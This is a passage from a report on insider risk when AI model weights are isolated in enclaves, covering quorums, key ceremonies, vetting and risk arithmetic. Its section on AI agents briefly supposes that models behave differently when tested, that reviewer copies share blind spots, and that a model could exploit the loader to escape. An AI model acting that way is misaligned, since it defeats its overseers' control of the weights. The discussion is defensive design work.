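An identity administrator manages the company's accounts and decides which roles each account holds. An administrator with none of the six duties may still be able to take all of them, for example by adding their own account to the group of signers or by resetting the login of a signer who is on holiday. A rule that requires two accounts doesn't stop someone who controls both, as the second attack on LiteLLM showed.

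Staff who manage company laptops have similar power, since their software can usually install a program on every approver's machine. The laboratory can limit both risks by having each approver sign with a hardware key that requires a touch. The KMS would keep its own list of those keys instead of consulting the company directory, and adding a key to the list would take as many approvals as changing the policy. Approvers would still need a trustworthy screen to see what they are signing.

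A manager can undermine the division of duties if everyone involved reports to them. For example, a director in charge of the author, reviewer and both policy administrators could get an unusual release approved by telling all four that it is urgent and confidential. At least one required approver should report to a different executive, who also decides that approver's pay and promotion. If the chief executive is a plausible risk, the approver has to come from outside the company.

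An engineer who covers as signer for a fortnight may keep the credential for a year, so the laboratory should check actual permissions against the duty matrix every night, including permissions inherited through groups. A married couple also shouldn't be the author and reviewer of the same change, and the laboratory can't tell from a list of accounts who is married to whom.

### Quorums and custody of the signing key

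A quorum requires M of N named people to approve an action. One way to enforce it is to split a secret into shares. Suppose the secret is 42, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The laboratory picks a random slope, say 5, and gives each person one point on a line:

f(x) = 42 + 5x

f(1) = 47, f(2) = 52, f(3) = 57

Any two points determine the line, and its value at zero is the secret. One point is consistent with any secret, because a line can run from it to any value at zero. Real systems do this arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that one share reveals nothing about the secret. For a quorum of M, the line becomes a curve of degree M − 1.

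When a secret is split into N shares, any M of which can reconstruct it, the choice of M and N balances the risk of theft against the risk of loss. A thief needs M shares, and the laboratory loses the secret if N − M + 1 shares disappear. In a three-of-seven scheme, a thief needs three shares, and the laboratory can lose four and still recover the secret.

Whoever combines the shares briefly holds the whole key, so the shares should be combined inside a hardware security module. More often, the module stores the key and allows its use only after enough people have presented smart cards. Keeping the key in the module stops people from copying it and using it elsewhere. RAND notes that several groups of attackers used code-signing keys stolen from Microsoft in hundreds of malicious programs. A module doesn't stop an authorised person from signing the wrong thing, so it also needs a quorum.

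A quorum can also approve something that none of its members intended. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, whose wallet required several people's signatures. The hackers had altered the web page where the signers checked the transaction, so the signers saw an ordinary transfer while their devices signed a different instruction. At the laboratory, each signer should get the code's measurement from an independent rebuild and compare it with the one they are asked to approve, using a device that the build team doesn't control.

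### A key ceremony in public

The best-known key ceremony protects the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses. One root key vouches, through a chain of signatures, for every signed name on the internet. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates these names, keeps the key in hardware security modules at two sites in the United States and normally uses it four times a year. A routine ceremony goes roughly like this:

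1. Staff and outside participants enter a secure room together. One safe holds the modules and another holds the smart cards. Different employees can open each safe.
2. Each site has seven crypto officers, who are volunteers from the internet community and don't work for ICANN. At least three take their smart cards from locked boxes whose keys they keep.
3. The administrator starts a laptop with no hard disk, using software on a read-only disc. The participants check the software's hash.
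4. Three of the cards activate a module.
5. The administrator loads a request to sign the next quarter's working keys. The company Verisign operates those keys, and the participants compare the request's hash with the one Verisign supplies.
6. The module signs the request. Staff then seal the equipment in numbered bags that show signs of tampering, and return it to the safes.

ICANN publishes the script, streams the ceremony live and releases the logs afterwards. Anyone can check whether a bag's number matches the one from the previous ceremony.

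The laboratory could copy most of this, with a closed group of auditors instead of the public. A full ceremony for each of its 26 releases a year would be excessive, so it could hold one each quarter to certify a release key that expires when the quarter ends. A smaller quorum could then sign releases with that key from separate offices. This quorum needs as much care as the full ceremony, because the KMS will accept whatever it signs.

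The DNS ceremony has had practical problems. In February 2020, a safe wouldn't open and ICANN called a locksmith. Two months later, the pandemic stopped most of the crypto officers from travelling. Several posted their keys to ICANN, and its staff used them to sign nine months of working keys in one session. ICANN explained the change in advance and kept the cameras on. But the staff whom the quorum normally restrains temporarily held the outside officers' credentials, and an insider might want to create that situation.

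### Emergency access

Companies often keep "break glass" accounts that bypass the usual approvals. Experts told RAND that particular employees, in technical operations or even the legal department, may be able to use these accounts to reach every relevant encryption key. The accounts worried RAND because they bypass many defences at once and some of the departments that hold them know little about technology. Software repositories that require several approvals also commonly have a bypass for urgent changes. RAND warns that an attacker may deliberately disrupt an important service, expecting staff to drop their precautions while they repair it.

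The safest emergency account has no access to the data key, D. During an outage, staff may need to stop servers, restart them or launch an enclave that the KMS already accepts. None of this requires a person to hold D. One authorised engineer should be able to disconnect the KMS alone. NIST cautions organisations to consider the risks of requiring two people to approve an action when public safety depends on an immediate response, and shutting down a dangerous model could be such a case.

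To restore a destroyed key management system (KMS), somebody must recover its master key. The laboratory can split that key among people at several sites and seal each share in a numbered bag. Opening a bag leaves physical evidence, even if an administrator controls every electronic log.

Any use of an emergency account should immediately alert the other approvers and the outside auditors through a system that the account can't switch off. Access should end automatically after an hour or so, and someone who wasn't involved should review a recording of the session the next working day. The laboratory should test the alarm every month, since an untested alarm may fail when an insider uses the account.

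### What vetting standards ask for

US regulations grade national security jobs at three levels, by how much damage the person in the job could do (eCFR, *Sensitivity level designations and investigative requirements*). RAND lists up to six steps in government vetting: a conditional job offer, a questionnaire, an initial screening, a background investigation, a decision on eligibility, and enrolment in continuous vetting. Continuous vetting checks records throughout a person's employment instead of waiting years for a new investigation. The government had enrolled its whole national security workforce in it by January 2025, according to the *PV Admin Transition Report* (2025).

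The most detailed proposal for AI developers comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants frontier laboratories to be able to reach RAND's top security level by 2028 or 2029. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) divides jobs into five sensitivity levels. Everyone completes a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, which the employer checks against sources it may lawfully use. The top two levels add interviews with the employee and with people who know them. The employer repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

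Rules on conflicts of interest get stricter at higher levels. From the third level, staff report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. From the fourth, they also give notice of travel, and at the fifth, they accept restrictions that apply after they leave. The case of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, shows why second jobs matter. US prosecutors said he had copied confidential files about Google's AI computing systems while secretly working with two companies in China, and a jury convicted him in January 2026.

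Thiergart and colleagues base the vetting levels on access to protected models and to security-critical infrastructure. The second criterion is essential for enclaves, because a policy administrator or loader author may never log in to a machine that holds plaintext weights. The laboratory should put its signers, policy administrators and identity administrators at the top level. External developers also need screening, for which NIST's catalogue has a separate control.

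### What AI developers say they do

Developers have published more about access controls than about vetting. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 still listed two-party control over access to weights. OpenAI said in a June 2024 post on securing its research infrastructure that several people had to approve access to stored research weights. The *Financial Times* reported the same month that Google and OpenAI were screening staff and recruits more strictly because of concerns about Chinese espionage.

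These accounts don't show which duties the approvers hold or whether anyone repeats the background checks. They also don't show compliance with the SL5 proposal. Security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI appear in its acknowledgements, but with a warning that they don't necessarily endorse all of it. In *Security* (2025), a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, one of the task force's leaders gave a personal estimate that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. The estimate dates from May 2025, and the laboratories may have improved since.

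### How well screening predicts insider acts

In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council imagined using a fairly accurate lie detector to test 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies. If the examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, 1,606 people would fail, 1,598 of them innocent. If they set it to accuse few innocent people, about 40 people would fail, but eight of the spies would pass.

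The chance that a person who fails the stricter test is a spy is therefore

8 ÷ 1,606 ≈ 0.5%

Most US private employers can't legally use a lie detector, but the arithmetic applies to any screening method when its targets are very rare. The same test would probably flag two or three honest people among the laboratory's 15 remaining insiders. A warning sign can justify further questions or a move to a less sensitive job, but it is weak evidence of guilt.

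The thorough vetting behind government clearances has also missed some well-known spies. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two lie-detector tests while spying for Moscow. RAND mentions Robert Hanssen of the FBI and Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for well over a decade. These cases can't show what share of spies vetting misses, because nobody knows how many it rejected or deterred.

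Monitoring staff after recruitment has somewhat better support. In 2005, Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues examined 49 cases of computer sabotage by insiders for the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University. About 30 per cent of the saboteurs had been arrested before, so a criminal record check would have missed most of them. An unpleasant event at work, such as a dismissal or a dispute, had triggered 92 per cent of the attacks, and 80 per cent of the insiders had behaved in ways that worried colleagues. But the study had no comparison group of honest staff, and many employees have disputes without sabotaging anything. It also covered only sabotage, and angry saboteurs may act more openly than people stealing for a foreign government.

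The laboratory should use warning signs mainly to help people early and to remove sensitive access before dismissing someone. NIST recommends that a single insider threat team combine technical records with information from human resources, and involve lawyers because this affects privacy.

### Coercion, nationality and fairness

Spies can recruit or coerce employees who aren't corrupt. According to RAND, a recruiter can hide who they work for and invent a cause that the employee supports, such as making AI companies more open or slowing AI down. The recruiter may ask for a small favour, then threaten to report the employee unless the employee does more. States can also threaten an employee's relatives. RAND cites accusations that Russia forced Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy by threatening to kill their families, and reports that China intimidates people abroad on an unusually large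 scale.

Employees with relatives in an authoritarian country may face pressure that their colleagues don't. Excluding all of them would be unfair and would remove many capable researchers. It would also often be illegal, because US law restricts discrimination by national origin and citizenship status, with exceptions such as jobs where a law or government contract requires citizenship. A citizenship requirement would not have excluded the spies Robert Hanssen and Ana Montes, who were both US citizens. ODNI's *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024) require government vetting to respect people's dignity and avoid unlawful discrimination.

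A quorum helps against coercion because threatening one approver is no longer enough to get the key. The laboratory should promise that anyone who reports a threat will keep their job and pay, even if they give up a sensitive duty for a while. It can also keep approvers' names from outsiders by using a transparency log that identifies each approver by a public key, with the matching name in a record that only the auditors can read.

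However much it spends, a private employer can't search intelligence files, and it may find it hard to check records in another country. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled how to screen people who aren't US citizens to an equivalent standard, or how much monitoring privacy laws in California and Illinois allow. They say laboratories may need the government's help to vet people well enough for SL5. Government help could improve the checks, but it might also give a government influence over who works on frontier AI. Employees who fail vetting should at least be told why where the law permits, and be able to correct mistakes or appeal to someone who didn't make the decision.

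### AI agents that hold permissions

An AI agent can write code, run builds and propose policy changes, but it has no criminal record, debts or former employers to check. Testing its behaviour is the nearest equivalent to an interview, though it may behave differently in use. Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned or compromised models as a distinct insider threat. They expect defences against state attackers to help, but version 0.1 of their standard has no measures specific to misaligned models.

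The standard does restrict where agents' code can run. Agents may run research experiments in confined environments, but nothing executes beside protected weights until it has passed testing and someone has signed it. (The standard calls the inner zone a "Weight Enclave", although it means an isolated network and not a trusted execution environment.)

The duty matrix should assign an agent's duties to everyone who can control it. An engineer who instructs one agent to write a change and another to review it is both author and reviewer. The same is true of an administrator who can edit the instructions of every agent in the company. Each agent needs its own identity and short-lived credentials, so that the records show which actions were the agent's and which were those of the engineer who started it.

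Several copies of a model don't form a quorum. Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves a particular kind of leak with probability 0.2. If three reviewers make independent mistakes, the chance that all three approve it is

0.2³ = 0.008, or 0.8%

If three copies of one model always make the same mistake, the chance remains 20 per cent. Real copies fall between these extremes, but a comment that deceives one can probably deceive the others. Models from different developers are better, although similar training data may give them some of the same weaknesses.

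The laboratory can let agents object to a release or withdraw a measurement, because a mistake would interrupt access to the weights rather than expose them. Agents can also draft policy changes, but people should supply every approval that the quorum requires. The laboratory should limit the number of drafts, since approvers will stop reading them if an agent submits 50 a day. It should also exclude a model from work on the loader and key release policy that protect its own weights, because a model trying to escape could exploit a flaw in either.

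## Does isolation reduce total insider risk or concentrate it?

At the hypothetical laboratory, isolation cuts the number of employees who can reach the weights from 300 to 15, but it gives some of those 15 power over every model that the KMS protects. On simple assumptions, the smaller headcount matters more, because each of the 15 would have to become about 20 times as likely to steal for total risk to return to its original level. That margin shrinks quickly if a foreign recruiter concentrates on the 15, if one key protects many models, or if managers drop other precautions because they trust the enclave.

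### Why isolation might reduce the risk

The case for a reduction has three premises:

1. Each person who can read the weights is a separate chance of theft, so fewer readers means less risk.
2. After isolation, the actions that could release the weights leave records.
3. A thief has to change code or a policy, which is harder than copying a file.

The premise about headcount is the strongest, and it applies to honest employees too, because an outsider who takes over a researcher's laptop can read whatever that researcher can. Isolation makes 285 laptops much less useful to someone trying to steal the weights.

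Records help mainly because the recorded actions are rare. A researcher who reads the weights every day can make one more copy without looking unusual. The laboratory edits its key release policy about once a week, so somebody could check every edit. But a record made after the event won't recover a leaked key.

Stealing the weights is difficult for code authors because they have to get a leak past reviewers. A policy administrator who can edit the policy alone can do it in a few minutes without any programming.

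### Why isolation might concentrate the risk

The opposing case also has three premises:

1. Each remaining insider is worth more to a recruiter.
2. One successful theft can expose every model under the same key.
3. Managers who trust the enclave may relax other controls.

How much the recruiter matters depends on whether thieves mostly volunteer or mostly respond to an approach. If they volunteer, the risk rises and falls with the number of people who have access. A foreign intelligence service is different, because it can choose whom to approach. Suppose it approaches three employees a year and each approach has a 2 per cent chance of success. The yearly risk is then

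1 − 0.98³ = 5.9%

and it is the same whether the service picks its three targets from 300 people or from 15. Isolation would not reduce this part of the risk at all, unless the service had trouble finding out who the 15 were or they were harder to recruit. Vetting, confidentiality about approvers' names and a quorum all matter more against a recruiter than headcount does.

The damage from one theft can also grow, because the same administrator may control the policies for every model.

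Nobody seems to have measured whether developers relax other controls after adopting enclaves, but it seems plausible. A manager might let hundreds of people download the encrypted weights, or stop funding an insider threat team because only 15 people appear to need watching.

### A simple model of the headcount

Let n be the number of people who could take the weights, and p the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. If they act independently, the chance of at least one theft is

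risk = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Assume that p is 0.05 per cent, or one person in 2,000 each year. For the laboratory before and after isolation, this gives

1 − 0.9995³⁰⁰ = 13.9%

1 − 0.9995¹⁵ = 0.75%

For the smaller group to be as dangerous as the larger one, each member's chance of stealing would have to rise to about 1 per cent, 20 times the original figure. The ratio is close to 300 ÷ 15 for any small p.

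The value of p is invented, but it can be checked roughly against experience. Suppose that five frontier developers each had 300 people with such access for three years, or 4,500 person-years in total. At 0.05 per cent a year, they should have suffered about two thefts between them, and the chance of none would be about 11 per cent. There seems to be no public case of a frontier developer's employee stealing its weights. The assumed p may therefore be somewhat high, although a careful thief might have gone unnoticed.

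Small changes to the other assumptions matter more:

| Assumption | People who could steal | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| No isolation | 300 | 13.9% |
| Isolation, and any of the 15 can succeed alone | 15 | 0.75% |
| As above, but only the four policy administrators can succeed alone | 4 | 0.2% |
| As above, but 20 operators can also exploit an old, flawed version | 24 | 1.2% |
| Any of the 15 can succeed alone, and 30 researchers keep plaintext copies | 45 | 2.2% |
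| Each of the 15 is 20 times as likely to steal | 15 | 14.0% |

The risk model should also include the number of AI models each thief takes. Suppose the laboratory has ten models, and a thief would have taken only the best one before isolation but could take all ten afterwards. The expected number of thefts a year falls from 0.15 to 0.0075, but the expected number of stolen models falls only from 0.15 to 0.075. Each remaining insider would then need to become only twice as likely to steal to cancel the benefit, rather than 20 times as likely. This comparison is harsh on isolation, since some storage administrators could probably have copied all ten models before it too, but it still adds to the case for separate keys with separate administrators.

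Enclaves account for only part of the reduction. The laboratory could move most researchers to restricted interfaces without buying special hardware. If this left 60 people with direct access, the yearly risk would fall from 13.9 to 3.0 per cent, and enclaves would then lower it to 0.75 per cent. RAND lists the two measures separately. It considers most of its urgent recommendations, including a shorter access list, feasible within about a year, and describes confidential computing as harder to implement than the rest.

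### When a theft needs two people

Suppose the laboratory divides duties so that nobody can get the key alone. If all 15 still act independently, the chance that at least two decide to steal in the same year is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁵ − 15p(1 − p)¹⁴ ≈ 105p² ≈ 0.003%

The 105 is the number of possible pairs among 15 people. A theft of this kind would happen about once in 38,000 years.

Nobody should believe that figure. Two people who steal together have usually influenced each other, or someone else has influenced both. Suppose that an employee who decides to steal has a 10 per cent chance of winning over a suitable colleague. The risk becomes

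0.75% × 10% = 0.075%

which is nearly 30 times the figure under independence. If there is also a 0.1 per cent chance each year that one manager pressures two subordinates into helping, that alone is more than the risk from the would-be thief's search for a partner. At these levels, a recruiter, a friendship or a shared boss matters far more than coincidence, so hiring more trustworthy individuals helps less than making the approvers independent of one another.

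There is some evidence that recruiters target more than one employee at the same company. Prosecutors accused two Twitter employees of helping Saudi officials who wanted to identify critics on the platform. According to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, a jury found Ahmad Abouammo guilty in 2022, while Ali Alzabarah left the United States before prosecutors could charge him. One case isn't enough to estimate how often insiders collude, but it is a reason not to multiply the two probabilities as if they were independent.

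The second person may not know about the theft. While the Google engineer Linwei Ding was in China promoting his own company, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google office in the United States so that he appeared to be at work. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* says the colleague was an intern. An approver who signs a release as a favour to a friend could do far more damage.

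Even under the 10 per cent assumption, requiring a second person cuts the risk to a tenth of what it would be if any of the 15 could act alone. That is a large reduction, but much smaller than the nearly 300-fold reduction that assuming independence gives.

### What employees have actually taken

Ding's case shows how little a successful theft may require. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages were about Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them together. The document doesn't list model weights among the stolen material.

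Google had limited this information to some of its staff and logged file transfers. TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* reports that, according to the indictment, Ding avoided detection by copying text from source files into the Notes application on his company laptop, converting the notes to PDF files and uploading those. A year of copying raised no alarm, which is evidence against relying on logs alone.

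In August 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned all seven of Ding's convictions for economic espionage, because prosecutors had not proved that he knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. His seven convictions for stealing trade secrets stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced him to just under a year in prison, with a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported in October.

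Isolating Google's weights would not have stopped Ding, because he took documents that engineers would still have needed. It would probably stop someone who tried to take weights the same way, since an ordinary engineer would have no readable copy. But Ding's job included writing software for Google's supercomputing data centres. Even after isolation, an engineer with that sort of job could well be one of the people who write code that can decrypt the weights.

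Such an engineer would need a different kind of plan from Ding's. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the August ruling described his theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", although at sentencing the same judge called it a "systematic, brazen effort". A disorganised thief can export notes for a year, but would have more trouble hiding a leak from several reviewers who were looking for one.

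Two older cases are similar. Anthony Levandowski downloaded thousands of files from a password-protected internal server at Google before leaving its self-driving car project, according to the Department of Justice. He received an 18-month prison sentence in 2020 and a presidential pardon in January 2021. Varun Gupta, an Intel engineer, copied thousands of files before he joined Microsoft in 2020. He pleaded guilty and received two years' probation in 2025. Neither man took model weights, and both used access that weight isolation would not have restricted.

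These prison sentences also weaken the argument that records deter thieves. Logs can identify an employee, but someone with a lucrative offer abroad may accept the risk if the likely punishment is a year or less.

In the most recent case, investigators accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, then an OpenAI engineer, of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive meeting room in September 2026. He has pleaded not guilty. The indictment of 27 October charges him with intercepting conversations, but not with stealing trade secrets or espionage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026). In November a judge released him on bail after prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports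 that investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, dozens of them from meetings at OpenAI, and that his trial is due to begin on 20 January.

OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data, according to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). If the allegations are true, he used his access to the building, which an enclave doesn't affect. Recordings of meetings could still help someone attack an enclave, for example by revealing who approves releases and when the next release is due.

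The case is also relevant to the recruitment premise, though less clearly than early headlines suggested. Prosecutors say a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly urged Alfozan to join an AI project in Saudi Arabia. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that he earned $385,000 a year, had received $2.2 million in equity on joining, and replied that he would not leave until his stock vested. His lawyer denies that he has any special or covert ties to the Saudi government. Urging someone to change jobs is different from asking them to steal, but if prosecutors have described the messages accurately, they suggest that foreign officials know individual AI engineers and court them personally.

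Both leaks of actual weights that RAND cites started outside the developer's staff. In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and somebody posted it online within days. In early 2024, the head of the French developer Mistral said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked an older Mistral model. Isolation could probably have prevented the Mistral leak if the customer had received encrypted weights that only an approved enclave could decrypt. Isolating LLaMA would have defeated part of the purpose of sharing it, because Meta wanted researchers to be able to study and modify the model.

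None of these cases shows an enclave preventing a theft by an AI developer's own employee. They suggest that insiders take what is easiest to take, so isolation might move some thefts from weights to other secrets. RAND notes that a model's architecture is much easier to steal than its weights, since an engineer can memorise it, and that many more people need to know it. A thief who switched to research secrets would still do harm, but a rival using them would have to pay for the training run.

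### Are privileged administrators more dangerous?

In Keeney and colleagues' 2005 study of 49 computer sabotage cases, employers had given 90 per cent of the insiders administrator or other privileged access when they hired them. That seems to support the concentration argument, because most of the laboratory's remaining insiders have such access. But the study doesn't count the honest employees who had the same access, so it can't show how likely a privileged employee is to attack.

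Let s be the share of all staff at those organisations who had privileged access. The rate of sabotage among privileged staff, divided by the rate among everyone else, is

(0.9 ÷ s) ÷ (0.1 ÷ (1 − s)) = 9(1 − s) ÷ s

The ratio would be 81 if one employee in ten had privileged access, and 9 if half did. It would equal the laboratory's break-even figure of 20 if about 31 per cent did. The study doesn't give this share, so the ratio could be above or below 20.

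Even a reliable ratio would reflect both temptation and opportunity. Administrators appear often among saboteurs partly because other employees can't do much damage to computer systems. All 300 people at the laboratory had the opportunity to steal weights before isolation, so the question is whether the 15 become more willing to steal them. Sabotage statistics are of very little help in answering it.

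Data on theft look more favourable to isolation. *The CERT Guide to Insider Threats* (2012), by Cappelli, Moore and Trzeciak, draws on hundreds of US cases. It associates sabotage with administrators and other technical staff who have privileged access. Theft of intellectual property more often involves scientists, engineers, programmers and salespeople who take material they already work with. Isolation removes access for this second group, the ordinary readers.

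Both collections consist of cases that somebody discovered and reported, often to the police. Employers settle some thefts quietly and never notice others. An administrator who can delete logs is presumably less likely to appear in the data than an engineer who uploads files to a personal account, so the figures may understate the danger from the people who remain.

### What RAND, developers and critics think

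RAND expects that letting fewer people read the weights and using confidential computing will reduce risk. It also recommends insider threat programmes and several overlapping layers of defence, which is good advice for developers tempted to relax other precautions. Its main source is interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. The interviews are good evidence of what well-informed people believed in 2024, but they include no comparison of thefts before and after isolation, because no developer was known to have tried it.

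Pattern Labs and Anthropic include malicious insiders in their threat model, but mostly as people who control what lies outside the enclave. For the most dangerous models, they suggest that even the owner might have no direct access to the weights. Their example of one policy edit that exposes everything is the clearest published illustration of how isolation can concentrate risk. They rely on sound technical reasoning about how the systems work and don't estimate how often employees would attempt an attack.

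Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, calls confidential computing "promising" and describes it as one part of a larger security system. The company sells security services to AI developers, and its chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, so its agreement with RAND isn't independent support.

No published critic seems to argue that isolation increases a developer's total insider risk. The closest criticisms are warnings from NVIDIA and Trail of Bits about particular powers, and an argument by Asad and colleagues about concentrated trust, which concerns chip vendors rather than the developer's staff. There is strong evidence that these powers exist, because anyone can read the documentation and test a policy edit. Whether the people who hold them will abuse them more often than 300 researchers would have abused read access is a matter of judgement.

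### When the reduction is real

Isolation reduces total insider risk only if the old direct access is gone. The laboratory should search for readable weights in training clusters, backups and researchers' own storage, and count everyone who can reach them. If all 300 people still have a copy somewhere, the original 13.9 per cent risk remains however good the enclave is, and the new powers to write, build and authorise its code add a little more.

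The roles also have to be separate in practice. If one policy administrator can act alone, someone trying to recruit an insider needs only that person. The laboratory can test the separation by asking a trusted employee in each role to try to obtain the key for a dummy model without help.

Someone who can stop a change to the code or policy has to see it before it takes effect. Google's logs didn't stop Ding, but a delay like the 72-hour one described earlier would give an auditor time to act.

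These conditions depend on one another. A delay does not stop a researcher who has a plaintext copy, and a little collusion can defeat a quorum whose members can all bypass the log. Removing plaintext access first gives the largest drop in modelled risk, from 13.9 to 0.75 per cent, but it also draws a recruiter's attention to the 15 people who are left. The laboratory should therefore have the quorum and the delay working before it destroys the last readable copy, and should keep its limits on downloading the encrypted files afterwards.
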